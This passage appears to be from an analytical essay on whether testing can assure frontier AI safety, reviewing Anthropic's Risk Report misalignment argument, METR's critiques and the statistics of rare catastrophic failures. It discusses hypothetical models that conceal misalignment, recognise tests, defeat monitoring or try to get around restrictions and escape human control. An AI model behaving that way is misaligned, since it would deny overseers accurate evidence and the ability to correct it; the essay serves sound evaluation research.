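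Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a full argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are likely to reduce catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

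Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence for the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It describes the strength of each with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on how far they overlap. If each would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time and they were independent, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time. If the same kind of concealment could defeat all of them, the figure could be as high as 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

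In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

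Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement on the premise that a model's capabilities are limited, which tests can support much more easily than the premise that its intentions are good. If a catastrophe would require the model to complete a certain difficult task, and the model fails in 60 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 5%. Getting this limit doesn't require observing a catastrophe or running millions of tests. But it supports the premise only if the model was really trying and had tools as good as it would have in use. The result also doesn't carry over to a more capable model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

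METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's risk reports, on AI systems automating research, show how quickly such a premise can weaken. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in the February report inadequate. A survey of Anthropic's staff had too few respondents to show much, and the report counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but described it as plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

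Reviewers can check more premises if they have more access. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators use such access to verify or falsify developers' individual safety claims. However, Cotra objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make claims specific enough to check this way, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Access to a company's records will help reviewers check premises about monitoring, scoring and updates well before it establishes what a model would do in a situation nobody has observed.

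### Frequent, reversible harm and rare, catastrophic harm

The case for relying on tests is strongest when failures are fairly common, easy to notice and fixable. A few thousand tests can then give a useful limit on the failure rate, and operators can soon correct a mistaken assumption from experience in service. If the refund chatbot mishandles one kind of order, the retailer can recover some of the money, repair the fault and test again. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if it keeps operating during repairs and some repairs are imperfect. In such cases, waiting for a complete understanding of the design could do more harm than the failures it would prevent.

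For rare and catastrophic harm, each part of this reasoning fails. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest that a risk to human existence might call for a failure probability of about one in a trillion. Supporting that figure by random testing would take three trillion tests without a failure, or 95 years at 1,000 tests a second, which is far more than any real evaluation could run. Even if a developer could run them, a 1% doubt about whether the model behaves in use as it does in tests would be ten billion times the target. Experience in service can't correct the mistake either, because the first failure may be the catastrophe.

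A lack of better alternatives doesn't make test evidence more informative, but defenders of testing can point to a real drawback of rejecting it. If nobody understands the inside of a large neural network and mathematical guarantees remain speculative, rejecting test evidence could mean never releasing an advanced model. A developer in this position can still limit what the model is able to do, for example by keeping it away from systems where it could cause irreversible damage. Tests of those limits are much easier to interpret than tests of the model's intentions.

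Tests and monitoring also give early warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking violations of less critical requirements, such as a self-driving car coming within a metre of a pedestrian, because these are much more common than collisions. A developer can similarly count an AI agent's blocked attempts to get around its restrictions. A rising count is a good reason to pause. The developer can use a low count to bound the risk of catastrophe only if they also know how often the restrictions would fail and whether the monitoring would notice an agent that got past them.
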